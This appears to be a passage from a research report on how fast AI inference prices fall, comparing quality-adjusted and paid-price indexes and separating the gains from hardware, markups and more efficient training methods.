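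The main weakness is the token counts. Artificial Analysis measured them once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied them to all earlier months. Two-thirds of the observations therefore combine an older price with a later token count, and the series don't capture any change in a model's token use over its life.

Zhu's series can't test Emberson and Roodman's estimate of a 13-fold fall per year, because they mostly describe models that a cost-minimizing buyer would have avoided. He has per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest in Emberson and Roodman's data. For the models he did measure, the fastest fall within any of his intervals is 4.6-fold per year (a log rate of −1.52).

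### Counting models by how much people use them

Zhu's main indexes give every listing the same weight, however much it is used. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, could weight models by use because they had weekly sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly all major developers. Their data cover 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026.

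The hedonic index holds constant a model's capability, output speed and context window (the amount of text it can handle at once), as well as whether it is a reasoning model and whether its weights are open. The quality-adjusted price falls 71% a year, or 3.4-fold, so it halves in under seven months.

The matched-model index from the same data falls only 14% a year when every model is weighted equally. Weighted by tokens, it rises about 11% a year, because two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, launched at promotional prices that their developers later raised. Posted prices changed in only 3.5% of the weekly observations. The fall in the price of capability therefore came from new models, as in Zhu's data.

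Buyers on OpenRouter move to those new models quickly. The typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025, then lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Its price never changed, so a matched-model index would record no drop during those weeks, even though most of its buyers had found something they preferred.

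The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid fell 17% a year, far less than the quality-adjusted price did. Much of the benefit therefore went into better models rather than smaller bills. The average also depends on which buyers switch models. In the three-model example, suppose buyers purchase a million tokens each of A and B in month 1, at an average of $2.50. If B's buyers switch to C, the average falls 40% to $1.50. If A's buyers switch instead, the average rises 20% to $3, even though posted prices are the same in both cases.

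The gap between Zhu's 40% and Zhang and colleagues' 71% probably comes mainly from the choice of models and the weighting. Zhu repeated his analysis for 56 models with OpenRouter usage data from 2025. The quality-adjusted price fell at a log rate of 1.94 a year with equal weights and 3.07 with token weights, compared with 0.51 for his full sample. These rates come from a single year and a slightly different method, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. The earlier start of the OpenRouter data is a less likely explanation, because the decline in Zhu's own index slowed to 0.26 a year when he extended it back to February 2024.

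OpenRouter's customers are also unusual in that they are mostly software developers who want an easy way to switch models. Large companies with negotiated contracts and people using chatbots directly don't appear in the data. Zhang and colleagues expect businesses that have tested a model carefully and built it into their systems to switch more slowly, so an index weighted by those businesses' use would probably fall more slowly too.

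### The OECD's index

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index covers a broader market and includes models that work with images and sound as well as text. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) report in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* that the index fell by 80% on average in two years. Zhu gives the exact period as March 2023 to January 2025 and converts the fall to a log rate of 0.88 a year, or a 58% annual fall.

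A methodological note, OECD's *AIKoD data*, explains how the researchers price text models. They collect catalogue prices from cloud providers and combine them as

price = 0.75 × p_in + 0.25 × p_out × c,

where *c* adjusts for hidden reasoning tokens, which the customer also pays for. Suppose a model costs $1 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and writes four hidden tokens for every visible one. The buyer pays for five output tokens to get one, so *c* should be 5 and the price $13.25 per million. Without the adjustment it would be $3.25. The note describes *c* as the ratio of final output tokens to total output tokens, which would be one-fifth here and would make reasoning models look cheaper than they are. The researchers presumably use the inverse, but anyone copying the formula should check.

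When several providers sell the same model, the OECD averages their prices, whereas Gundlach and colleagues use the lowest, so the OECD figure is closer to what a buyer pays without shopping around. The OECD index measures the quality of text models by combining MMLU, GPQA, the regularly updated LiveBench test, and ratings based on which answers people prefer. Zhu's audit flagged both MMLU and GPQA Diamond, so the index may have the same problem.

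A newer policy brief, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, reports that the index for text models fell nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 51% a year. The brief also warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task, so the cost of using AI can rise even while this index falls.

### What firms actually pay

Zhu and the OECD both use posted prices, which can be several times higher than what customers pay. Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills, can observe the payments directly. According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, its research on AI adoption uses spending by more than 70,000 US businesses. Ramp's data on token prices come from the firms that use its tool for tracking AI spending.

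Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* reports that those firms paid an average of $0.62 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. The list price was $3.00 for input and several times more for output. Ramp attributes the gap to caching, the reuse of stored input at a discount. Firms that reuse more of their input pay less per token even if sellers' prices stay the same.

From January 2025 to April 2026, token use among these firms grew by 1,001% and spending by 497%. They bought eleven times as many tokens for six times as much money, so the average price per token fell by 46%, or about 39% a year. The match with Zhu's 40% is a coincidence, because Ramp's figure doesn't hold quality constant. Firms were moving to more expensive models for much of this time, and premium models rose from 5.7% of costs in June 2025 to 55.9% in April 2026.

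The price paid then fell quickly during 2026, even as the cost of renting AI chips rose (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in early September. By late October it was 48% below its late-February peak of $1.22 (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*). That index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. A broader index from the data company Silicon Data fell 54% from late May to October. In November, Kharazian (2026) reported a further 21% drop in Ramp's average price over one month, in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

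These are falls from a peak, so converting them to yearly rates would exaggerate the trend. Ramp's figures also come from more than one series. The index stood at $1.15 in March, while Ramp's separate study of token costs gives an average of $0.72 for April. Joining the two would create a sudden drop that probably never happened.

Only part of the fall in 2026 reflects cheaper AI of the same quality. In *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026), Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the fall to a mix of price cuts and customers choosing simpler models. Agents also lower the average price per token because they reread a lot of stored input, which is cheap. In September, firms paid OpenAI 48 cents per million tokens and Anthropic 90 cents, so a customer that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would typically lower the average whether or not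 the new model did the work equally well.

### Reconciling the rates

The right measure depends on its purpose. The threshold method measures how cheaply a machine can reach a given standard. Adjusting total AI spending for inflation requires a hedonic index, preferably weighted by use, and preparing a budget requires the average price paid. The table gives all rates as percentage changes per year, except Ramp's figure, which is the fall from its 2026 peak.

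| Measure | What it holds fixed | Buyers and prices covered | Months | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman, threshold method | Test score | Buyers who always choose the cheapest system; price per question | 2023–2026 | −92% (13-fold) |
| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic | Capability, speed, context window and model type | OpenRouter customers; list prices weighted by tokens | Feb 2024–Oct 2026 | −71% |
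| André and colleagues, quality-adjusted | Benchmark quality | No specific buyers; cloud catalogue prices for text, image and sound models | Mar 2023–Jan 2025 | −58% |
| OECD, quality-adjusted | Benchmark quality | No specific buyers; cloud catalogue prices for text models | Jan 2024–Apr 2026 | −51% |
| Zhu, hedonic | Estimated capability | No specific buyers; list prices with equal weights | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | −40% |
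| Zhu, matched-model | The individual model | No specific buyers; list prices with equal weights | Jan 2025–Jul 2026 | −7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, matched-model | The individual model | OpenRouter customers; list prices weighted by tokens | Feb 2024–Oct 2026 | +11% |
| Zhang and colleagues, average price paid | Nothing | OpenRouter customers | Feb 2024–Oct 2026 | −17% |
| Ramp, average price paid | Nothing | US businesses that track AI spending with Ramp | Jan 2025–Apr 2026 | −39% |
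| Phillips, Ramp's price index | Nothing | US businesses buying from OpenAI and Anthropic | Feb–Oct 2026 | −48% in eight months, from a peak |

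## Separating cheaper hardware and thinner margins from better software

A price series shows how fast AI gets cheaper but not why. The seller may have a more efficient model, cheaper chips or a smaller profit. The cause matters for forecasts, because a seller can give up its profit only once, while engineers may keep improving the software for years. Writing the price per task as a product helps to separate the causes:

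price per task = n × c × k × m

The price of a task is *n* × *c* × *k* × *m*, where *n* is the number of tokens per task, *c* is the computation per token, *k* is the seller's cost per unit of computation, and *m* is the markup (the price divided by the serving cost). If *n* and *c* each halve while *k* and *m* each fall by a fifth, the price falls by a factor of 1/(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8), or 6.25.

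A model that uses 20 billion parameters for each token performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a task of 10,000 tokens would take about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it rented for $3.10 an hour in November 2026, according to Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. At full speed the task would cost 0.03 cents. But chips are idle much of the time until data arrives, and at a tenth of full speed the task would cost 0.34 cents. If the seller charges twice its cost, the buyer would pay about 0.7 cents.

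### Tokens per task and computation per token

Tokens per task depend mostly on how long a model reasons. Price per token is the product of the other three factors. In the FrontierMath example, GPT-5.2's price per token was nearly three times o4-mini's. GPT-5.2 may have needed more computation per token or carried a higher markup, but the price alone is not enough to tell which.

New capabilities often increase token use. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, makes new tasks possible largely by teaching the model to use longer outputs effectively. Across all the models Gundlach and colleagues collected, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because larger models and longer reasoning offset the cheaper tokens.

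Computation per token depends mainly on the number of active parameters, those the model uses for that token. Better training methods and distillation let a smaller model reach the same score. A mixture-of-experts model instead divides its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups for each token. The seller must still keep all the parameters in memory, so the cost usually falls by less than the computation.

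Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the best-value open-weight models at moderate and high cost on GPQA Diamond were mixture-of-experts designs. Models that use all their parameters for every token were cheaper at the lowest scores but leveled off at about 60% correct. The comparison doesn't prove that the design caused the savings, since the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and had other improvements.

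### Chips and the software that runs on them

The cost per unit of computation depends on a chip's rent and how much work the chip does per hour. Nvidia's newer B200 rented for $6.94 an hour in November 2026, 2.2 times as much as an H100, so it saves money only if it does more than 2.2 times as much work per hour.

Software has a large effect on that amount of work. To write one token, a chip must read the model's active parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. With batching, the chip reads the parameters once and uses them to write the next token for every request in the batch. Larger batches make each token cheaper but usually make each customer wait longer.

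Quantization lowers numerical precision by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data the chip has to read, but may reduce accuracy. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The chip does no less arithmetic for the large model, but it reads that model's parameters less often. These techniques can lower *k* on an unchanged chip, so a fall in *k* does not measure hardware progress alone.

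These gains can come quickly. *Who Captures the Value If AI Inference Becomes Cheap?* cites Nvidia's claim that software updates cut the cost of running open models on the B200 from 11 cents to 2 cents per million tokens in two months. Nvidia sells the chip, so it has an interest in the result. Part of the gain probably came from adapting code to new hardware, which engineers can do only once per chip.

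A price cut on an unchanged model narrows the possible causes. *The Real AI Cost War* reports that OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% in June 2025, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens, and credited better serving software. ARC Prize tested the model and found the same performance as before. If the model and its token use didn't change, the whole cut came from *k* and *m*, but OpenAI's explanation covers only *k*.

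### Why markups can't drive a long decline

If a seller keeps a fraction *g* of its revenue after paying for inference, its markup (price divided by inference cost) is 1/(1 − *g*). Epoch AI estimates the margin *g* at 30% for GPT-5, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%, which gives a markup of 1.4, with a range of 1.3 to 1.8.

A markup can fall only until the price equals the seller's cost, below which the seller loses money on each sale. Suppose competition drives a margin from 80% to zero over three years. The price falls from five times cost to cost, or 1.7-fold a year. At Roodman and Bye's average of 13-fold a year, the price would fall about 2,200-fold in the same time. Thinner markups can explain a sharp drop soon after a launch, but little of a decline that lasts for years.

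### How Gundlach and colleagues isolate software

Gundlach and colleagues use the lowest prices of open-weight models as a stand-in for serving costs because they assume competition keeps markups small. They divide the yearly decline in these prices by 1.43 to account for hardware progress, which leaves a software gain of about threefold a year.

They estimate the effect of competition by comparing price declines for closed and open-weight models. Their published rates cover all models together and open-weight models alone, and dividing one by the other gives an approximate split:

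| Cause | GPQA Diamond, factor per year | Mock AIME, factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Thinner markups | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| All causes | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The software estimates for the two tests are almost the same, so nearly all the difference between the totals is attributed to competition. "Software" here includes shorter answers, fewer active parameters, better training data and fuller use of each chip.

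The 90% confidence intervals for the software factor are wide, from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 on the mock AIME. The result also depends on including only models that offered the best value when they came out. With every open-weight model included, the software factor is 1.9 on the mock AIME and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, and the latter would mean that efficiency got slightly worse. These lower figures don't show that software failed to improve, because developers build many models for speed or for skills these tests don't cover. But the threefold estimate applies only to the best-value models.

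Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with that of Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who controlled for hardware and found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025. If that gain covers two full years, it averages only about 1.8-fold a year, so it supports Gundlach and colleagues' result less strongly than the similar figures suggest.

### Testing the stand-in for serving cost

The method first appeared in a LessWrong post by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, who put the software gain at three- to tenfold a year. One commenter questioned whether the lowest open-weight price matches the cost of serving one more request (the marginal cost). One of the researchers, replying for the team, agreed that many providers set prices for fast service, which costs more because it requires smaller batches. Using the cheapest provider's price reduces this problem but may not remove it. The reply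 cites a theoretical model of inference costs by Ege Erdil but no measurements.

The estimate assumes that markups stayed constant, though they need not be zero. If every host charged 50% above cost throughout, prices would still fall at the same rate as costs. But if markups shrank from 50% to 10% between April 2024 and November 2025, that alone would have lowered prices 1.2-fold a year, and the software gain on GPQA Diamond would drop from 3.2-fold to about 2.6-fold a year.

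The allowance for hardware is another weak point. The 30% figure is a long-run trend for AI chips, but a host that rents its chips pays whatever the market charges that month. The forum post avoided this problem by comparing older and newer models at their current prices, so every host was using current hardware. When the researchers tracked the cheapest open-weight model in each score range, the price of matching a given score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell about 12-fold a year. A regression on a wider set of models gave a three- to fourfold annual decline. Comparing current prices may exaggerate the decline, because old models can look expensive once their cheapest hosts drop them.

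The researchers also tried three other benchmarks and found broadly similar but much noisier rates. GPQA Diamond had only two data points in the top score range. They also found that input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices, so a single blended rate overstates the price decline for reasoning models, which produce far more tokens than they take in.

### Token prices and chip rents in 2026

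In 2026, token prices fell while chip rental prices rose. Phillips concludes that AI costs more to provide than companies can charge for it, and that the gap is widening. That conclusion holds only if the work done per chip didn't rise enough to make up the difference.

Silicon Data's token index fell 54% from late May to October. The spot rent (the price without a long contract) for an Nvidia B200 chip rose 28% from May to November, according to *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. Rents on 12-month and 24-month contracts rose 22% and 14%. A seller that paid the spot rent and charged the index price would have needed to sell 2.8 times as many tokens per chip-hour to keep the same margin (1.28/0.46).

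Ordinary software progress probably doesn't explain all of that. At 3.2-fold a year, efficiency improves 1.8-fold in six months, which leaves a factor of about 1.6 unexplained. Some of the rest may come from thinner margins. Phillips points to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's renewed momentum partly to aggressive price cuts.

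The rest may come from customers moving to cheaper models, which lowers a use-weighted index such as Silicon Data's. That index fell from $0.79 to $0.65 per million tokens between November 14 and November 21. A drop that fast more likely reflects price cuts or a shift between models than a week of engineering progress.

Rising rents also point to strong demand for chips. If each chip-hour yields twice as many tokens but customers buy three times as many, sellers need 50% more chip-hours. From October to November, paid token use rose 79% while the average price fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending rose only 8%, compared with 40% the month before. Companies also rent chips to train new models, so high rents don't necessarily mean that serving existing customers takes more hardware.

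The shortage may be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of advanced chips in recent weeks. Rental rates also vary with how they are measured. In mid-October, an index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was 29% higher at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That gap is as large as the B200's rent increase over six months, so an analyst who switched measures could mistake the difference for a trend.

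### Do sellers' losses flatter the trend?

A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article argues that prices fall partly because investors subsidize customers. On this view, adding AI companies' losses back into their prices would make the price curve much flatter.

OpenAI's results give a rough upper limit on this effect. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) report that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. To break even on the same sales volume, OpenAI would have had to charge 2.09 times as much. Raising the final price by that factor turns a three-year decline of 13-fold a year into one of about 10-fold a year. Over a single year, it turns a 13-fold decline into one of about 6-fold, so the effect matters most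 for short series.

Even this overstates the correction, because it assumes that OpenAI was breaking even at the start. The trend depends on how losses change relative to revenue. OpenAI lost about $1.50 per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Adding losses to the price would therefore make it fall faster over those months. Both figures exclude stock-based pay, which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter and would raise that quarter's ratio of costs to revenue from 2.09 to 2.35.

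Anthropic's loss was much smaller. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16,956 million, so charging 3.3% more for the same sales would have covered it. The company mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

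The estimated price at which a company would break even can depend heavily on which loss figure is used. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's stock rose, and that cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion. An estimate based on the net loss would multiply Anthropic's prices by six, while one based on cash flow would not raise them at all.

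Operating losses also include the costs of research, training, salaries and free users, none of which is part of the cost of serving a paid task. In Epoch AI's central estimates for GPT-5, the margin was 30% of revenue after subtracting only inference costs, and −5% after also subtracting other operating costs, excluding research and development.

Anthropic's average markup must have been well above 1. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Even if all of that had gone to serving customers, revenue would have been 1.7 times the cost, and some of it surely went to training and research. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of the revenue came from token use rather than subscriptions, so the average markup is some evidence about token prices in particular.

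An average can still hide a model sold at a loss, and company accounts don't break costs down by model. The threshold method is particularly exposed to this problem because it looks for the lowest price and so tends to pick subsidized offers. Open-weight prices offer some reassurance. Most hosts don't bear the cost of developing the models, and the price of a given score still fell 4.6- to 4.7-fold a year in Gundlach and colleagues' best-value sample. But some of those hosts may also sell below cost.

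A more direct check is to run an open-weight model on a rented chip and measure how many tokens it generates per second. If a B200 rents for $6.94 an hour and generates 10,000 tokens a second across all its users, a million tokens cost 19 cents. A host that charges 5 cents must be getting nearly four times as many tokens from each chip, paying far less rent or losing money. Nvidia's 2-cent figure would require about 96,000 tokens a second at that rent, which is realistic only for a small or very sparse model with many simultaneous users.

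## Estimating how fast training methods become more efficient

Part of the roughly threefold yearly software gain comes from more efficient training methods. Researchers measure this part as algorithmic efficiency, the reduction in computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. If reaching that level took 10²⁴ arithmetic operations last year and takes 2.5 × 10²³ this year, training has become four times as efficient.

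### Effective computation

To put models from different years on one scale, analysts convert physical computation *C*, the number of operations in a training run, into effective computation:

C_eff = C × A,

where *A* is the efficiency multiplier relative to the methods of a chosen base year. Effective computation is what the base-year methods would have needed to produce the same performance.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its next one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It has a curve from earlier experiments of how performance rises with computation under the 2025 methods. On that curve, matching the new model would have taken 10²⁶ operations. The new model's effective computation is therefore 10²⁶, and *A* is 10²⁶/(3 × 10²⁵),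 or about 3.3. Effective computation grew tenfold, by a factor of 3 from the larger run and 3.3 from better methods. Davidson guesses that rumors of tenfold yearly efficiency gains at AI companies come from this kind of calculation.

Outsiders rarely have such curves. They collect results for many models, fit performance to computation and release date, and attribute whatever computation doesn't explain to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that remains after economists account for labor and capital. The residual also includes errors, so an analyst who underestimates a new model's training computation will overestimate its efficiency. Newer models tend to use both newer methods and more computation, so the two effects are hard to separate.

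### Estimates from 2020 to 2025

In an early estimate, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that training a model to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a factor of 1.7 a year. Hernandez and Brown thought this might strongly understate progress, because the comparison begins only once a model can do the task. Reaching AlexNet's level with much older methods might have taken an astronomical amount of computation, and the comparison leaves out the advances that first made it feasible. Price series also leave out this early progress.

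Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using tests of how well a model predicts text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and training data:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β.

*L* is the loss, a measure of error in predicting the next token, and *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove. *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assume that better methods raise the effective values of both *N* and *D* by a fixed percentage each year. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective computation.

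"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall per year. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold per year. Growth in physical computation contributed more to progress over the period than better methods did. The study covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and not later stages such as reinforcement learning.

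A second study avoids relying on text prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, much as Zhu did for his price index. They then related capability to training computation:

capability = k × ln C + b.

*k* is the gain in capability from more computation, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes that share a training recipe, so that methods stay constant while computation varies. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

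This estimate is very sensitive to *k*. The first two Llama generations imply fivefold and fourfold declines, while the third implies a twentyfold decline. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the third result but have no strong reason to exclude it. The central estimate rises to ninefold if they track the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models. They left out distilled models, whose own training runs don't include all the computation behind their performance.

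On the same figures, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods supplied roughly 0.30 of that, or just over half. Physical computation would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to supply the remaining 0.25.

### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

The formulas above assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to find the innovations responsible for the roughly 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that the 2024 study reported between 2012 and 2023.

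The researchers first removed individual improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the tested improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, a type of network common before 2017. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens raised the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

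Most of the missing gain appears only at larger scale. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending the Transformer and LSTM curves to 2023 training runs gives a 352-fold reduction. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier total. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the result is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve.

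The measured rate also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more and more computation. The models' efficiency multiplier grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer, which is a growth rate of zero. A yearly rate is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the reference method and the size of the training run.

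This is a particular problem for prices at a fixed capability level, because the training run needed to reach that level shrinks as methods improve. In Davidson's invented figures, mixture-of-experts gives a fourfold saving at 10²⁵ operations but only a 1.1-fold saving at 10²⁰. A method that helps a lot at the frontier may do little for the small model that sets the lowest price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better methods may have given only a 20-fold saving at 10¹⁶ operations, less than the 32-fold gain they assume for hardware.

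This discount should not be too large, for two reasons. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that methods may favor large runs because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that worked at that scale. Developers who wanted cheap small models might have found different improvements. Frequent measurement also limits the distortion. In Davidson's example, the 2026 methods, retested with 2025's 10²⁵ operations, match what the older methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to achieve. This reduces the gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, a much smaller correction than in comparisons that span a decade.

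### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in late 2026

Until recently, outsiders had to estimate how much computation frontier models used. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his argument and a statement by his colleague Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many took far fewer.

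*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. A reply there points out that "most" would still be true if the largest models, Fable and Mythos, had used more. Anthropic may also be unusual. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports McCandlish saying that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data.

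At the sixfold annual rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would match a run of 6 × 10²⁶ with 2025 methods or 3.6 × 10²⁷ with 2024 methods, so models could improve a lot without larger runs. But a ceiling on training computation doesn't establish that rate. An analyst would need to know how much computation was actually used to train two models of equal performance from different years.

Kaplan also called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A count of the operations in one training run excludes the experiments that made the run efficient, so when computation per run falls, the cost of developing models doesn't necessarily fall by the same factor.

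OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. The acceleration could come from better methods, better data or more computation, and the losses alone can't show how much each contributed.

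Pretraining loss also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index, as 机器之心 reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score on the same index, 137 to o3's 149. An efficiency estimate based on text prediction, like the eight-month halving, would leave out those gains.

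### The densing law

If more efficient training lets a smaller model reach the same score, the price of use falls, because processing each token takes about two operations per active parameter.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how quickly smaller models catch up with larger ones. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters,

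where effective parameters are the number that a model from a fixed reference series would need for the same score. A 2-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Across 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Xiao and colleagues call this trend the densing law. At that rate, the parameters needed for a given score fall about 12-fold a year.

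For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched or beat the four-month-older Mistral-7B with 35% of the parameters. Xiao and colleagues reason that inference costs should also fall exponentially, and report that the cost of GPT-3.5-level performance fell 267-fold from January 2023 to the time of their paper. Cheaper chips, better serving software and thinner markups also contributed to that drop.

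Density rises faster than training efficiency partly because density doesn't count training computation. Xiao and colleagues assume 1 trillion training tokens for the reference models, regardless of how many the tested model used. A developer can therefore raise a small model's density by training it on 10 trillion tokens, even without better methods. This makes the model cheaper to use but more expensive to train.

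Small models have improved more at reasoning than at recalling facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested the factual knowledge of 100 open-weight models released from September 2023 to June 2026. At a given time, a model ten times larger scored about 15 percentage points higher. At the densing law's rate of improvement per parameter, models of a fixed size would have gained 1.29 points a month. They gained 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Density rose on reasoning benchmarks over the same period. Prices for tasks that depend on obscure facts may therefore fall more slowly than prices for mathematics, unless a small model can look the facts up cheaply.

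### Why a training rate is not a price rate

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and its developer trains it on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A year later, training methods are six times as efficient. How much cheaper the same score becomes depends on what the developer does with the saving:

| Choice | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Score | Computation per task |
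|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Original | 1 |
| Shrink model and data equally | 41 billion | 0.8 trillion | 2 × 10²³ | Original | 0.41 |
| Train a small model for longer | 9 billion | 23 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Original | 0.09 |
| Build a larger model with four times the training budget | 200 billion | 4 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Higher | 2 |
| Shrink equally, then triple the reasoning | 41 billion | 0.8 trillion | 2 × 10²³ | Higher | 1.2 |

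The second row splits the sixfold saving equally between parameters and data, so each falls by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. *The Price of Progress* also treats a model's size as roughly proportional to the square root of its training computation. If developers always kept this balance, a threefold yearly fall in computation per token would require a ninefold yearly gain in training efficiency.

In the third row, the training budget stays the same and the saving goes toward training a much smaller model on more data. The calculation uses the scaling law above and assumes that both exponents are one-third, that model size and data contribute equally in the original model, and that the efficiency gain makes parameters and data more effective by the same factor. Computation per task then falls 11-fold, almost twice the gain in training efficiency. The figure depends on the exponents, and real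 models may depart from the formula when trained on so much data for their size.

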